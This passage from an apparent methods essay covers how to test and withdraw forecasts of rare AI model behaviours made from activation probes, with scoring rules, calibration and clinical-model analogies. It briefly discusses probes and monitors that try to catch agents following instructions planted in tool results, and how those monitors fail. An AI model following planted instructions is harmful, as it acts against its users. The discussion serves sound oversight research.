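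Comparing activations with a weak text classifier makes them look more useful than they are. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a response would be correct from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, in cases where those tokens did not yet state the answer. Surface features gave an AUROC of 0.515, word statistics 0.641 and activations 0.758. Activations therefore appeared to add 0.24 over surface features but only 0.12 over word statistics. A fine-tuned language model that read the same text did better still, so activations did not beat every text-based method across questions.

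### Freezing the forecast and waiting

An evaluator who has seen the outcomes can nearly always find a reason to prefer the layer, threshold or reweighting that fits them. To prevent this, developers can deposit the complete forecast with a public registry that records the date, before the outcomes are known. The deposit should also include the probe and the scoring rule.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how registering a test in advance can expose a probe that fails. Sion tested whether a language model's activations contain information about the path the model did not choose in a small symbolic world. He registered the probe and the criterion for success beforehand and ran the test once on sealed data. On 293 pairs of cases, the probe's accuracy was 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used the text and the model's visible choice. Without the registration, a researcher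 could have tried other probes until one succeeded and reported only that one. Sion did try other designs, but labelled the next one exploratory.

The rules should also specify how much data the test needs. Gao required at least 40 test cases in which an agent did something unsafe, found 38, and reported the data as insufficient instead of adding more. For medical models, Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases of the less common outcome, although *External validation of clinical prediction models* found calculations based on simulations more reliable. If a behaviour is uncommon, following the rule of thumb can require grading hundreds of thousands of live answers.

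After release, the evaluators measure the rate during the period they named. Williams and colleagues used days 7 to 21. Ideally, people who did not make the forecast should do this, as *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* recommends for medicine. They should first compare the mix of prompts with the one the forecast assumed, because a wrong guess about the users and a failed probe need different remedies.

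Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If a developer adds a filter because of a high forecast, the live rate may be low even though the forecast would have been right without the filter. The same happens in medicine when doctors treat the patients a model marks as high-risk. The forecast should therefore state which safeguards it assumes. If the behaviour is mild enough, the developer can leave a small random share of traffic unfiltered and measure the rate there.

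### Scoring the result

Testing a forecast requires more than one score. In the table, F is the forecast rate, R is the actual rate, and K is the number of cases among N live answers.

| Score | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Factor error | The larger of F/R and R/F | Whether the forecast was too high or too low |
| Binomial log loss | −[K ln F + (N − K) ln(1 − F)] / N | Large errors on rare behaviours, when averaged with common ones |
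| Direction of change | Whether the rate rose or fell as forecast | The size of the change |
| Interval coverage | Share of populations whose rate lies inside the interval | Whether the intervals are narrow enough to be useful |
| Calibration intercept | Average error of the prompt-level predictions, in log odds | Errors that cancel between high and low scores |
| Calibration slope | Real differences between prompts relative to predicted ones | Whether the average is right |
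| Worst-group error | Largest factor error among groups named in advance | Groups that nobody named |

Factor errors are easy to understand but unreliable when there are few cases. To avoid dividing by zero, Williams and colleagues use Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K cases in N answers as (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead of K/N. Suppose the forecast and the true rate are both 3 per 100,000, and a sample of 100,000 answers happens to contain one case. The smoothed rate is 1.5 per 100,000, so a perfect forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of 2.

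The log loss is lowest on average when the forecast F equals the true rate R, so evaluators cannot improve their expected score by reporting a rate they don't believe. At low rates, a wrong forecast adds about R ln(R/F) − R + F to the loss. Forecasting half the true rate adds 0.19R, which is 100 times as much for a behaviour with 300 cases per 100,000 answers as for one with 3. A tenfold overestimate adds 6.7R, but a tenfold underestimate adds only 1.4R, whereas the Itakura–Saito loss for rare outputs penalises the underestimate more. A developer who mainly fears underestimating a danger should therefore report the results for each behaviour, including the direction of the error, as well as the average loss.

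The calibration intercept and slope come from fitting the graded outcomes to the probe's predictions:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = c + S · ln(p̂ / (1 − p̂))

Here p̂ is the predicted probability for a prompt and r the actual one. Evaluators first estimate the intercept c with the slope S fixed at 1. An intercept of 0 is ideal, while 0.69 means that the real odds are twice the predicted ones. This c is the same constant that corrects threshold drift. Evaluators then estimate S in a second fit, with c left free. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, two prompts whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 100 have real odds that differ by a factor of 10. The average prediction can still be right, but it will become wrong if the new users send more high-scoring prompts.

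The results should report errors separately for different groups of cases. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor that read only the text raised false alarms in 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but in 14.3% of those that involved the messaging program Slack. Collins and colleagues ask studies to report performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals.

### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay high for years while the predicted rates become badly wrong. This happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7, while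 the AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Van Calster and colleagues add that rules such as "validated if the AUROC exceeds 0.8" have no scientific basis.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Gao tested probes that predict whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in the web pages, messages and other tool results it reads. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt when its threshold was set for false alarms in at most 5% of harmless cases. A second probe, with a threshold meant for at most 10% false alarms, raised them in 18.7% of cases. Gao calculates that an excess this large would have a probability below 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

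The probe with the highest AUROC can be the worse choice. On the refusal data, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original probe, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, on data Gao had already examined, and a similar probe for the 5% setting did much worse than the original.

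### Matching the evidence to the use

A forecast that is too inaccurate for one decision may be good enough for another:

| Use | Evidence needed | Evidence so far for activations |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which answers people audit | The selected answers contain more cases than a random sample of the same size | Good rankings on several test collections |
| Raising alarms on single requests | False alarms stay near their target on new data, and enough cases trigger an alarm | None of Gao's four tests met the full standard |
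| Comparing two groups of users | Past comparisons had the right direction and size | No test against live rates |
| Deciding whether to release a model | A calibrated rate, an interval tested on held-out populations, and rates for important groups | No published test |

An audit can use a probe's mediocre ranking because people read the selected answers before anyone acts on them. If the audit also samples the remaining answers, a probe failure only wastes the reviewers' time.

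A release decision has no such protection. Suppose the developer's limit is 1 case per 10,000 answers and the forecast for a new population is 0.5 per 10,000. With the spread from the six populations above, the interval is about 0.2 to 1.2, so the rate could exceed the limit even though the forecast is half of it. Recording activations on more prompts from the old populations would barely narrow the interval. The developer could instead grade answers from the new population, start with a small group of users or add a safeguard.

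### When to withdraw a forecast

Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, which usually goes unstated. A developer can state it in advance by listing the events that end a forecast's validity:

- The model's weights or system prompt change. Duan recommends testing probes again after any fine-tuning. Small updates can be enough. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals, and the AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 8 points.
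- The grader changes, or its agreement with people falls below the level set at the start.
- More than a stated share of live prompts, for instance 5%, are of a kind that the measurement set lacked.
- The error for a named group exceeds its limit, even if the overall rate is right.
- The live count is too high or too low to fit the interval.

The developer needs to set numbers for the last rule before the release. Suppose the developer tests the forecast of 5 to 20 cases per 100,000 answers over four weeks by grading 50,000 random answers each week. At the upper end of the forecast, the expected count is 10 a week, and a count of 19 or more would occur in only 0.7% of weeks. A trigger of 19 is therefore reasonable, since over four weeks it would wrongly end the use of a correct forecast at most 3% of the time. But the rule is slow to detect moderate errors. If the true rate were 25 per 100,000,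 a week's count would reach 19 only about one time in 20. A forecast that is too high is even harder to detect from weekly counts, because even a correct forecast would produce no cases in 8% of weeks if the true rate were at its lower end. The developer should therefore also test the total for all four weeks. Three or fewer cases would be a clear sign that the forecast was too high.

When a forecast fails, the developer should go back to relying on directly sampled answers while looking for the cause. The answers that revealed the failure can help repair the forecast, but the repaired forecast must be tested on new ones.
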